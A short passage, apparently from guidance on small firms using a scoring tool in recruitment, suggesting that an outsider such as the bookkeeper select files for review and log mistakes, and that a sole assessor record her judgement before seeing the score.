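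In such a company, the owner may have to be the managing director, who also pays for the tool and benefits from its savings. She could ask someone outside recruitment, such as the bookkeeper, to choose the files for review and keep the list of mistakes. If only one person can judge applications, that person can still record her opinion before looking at the score.
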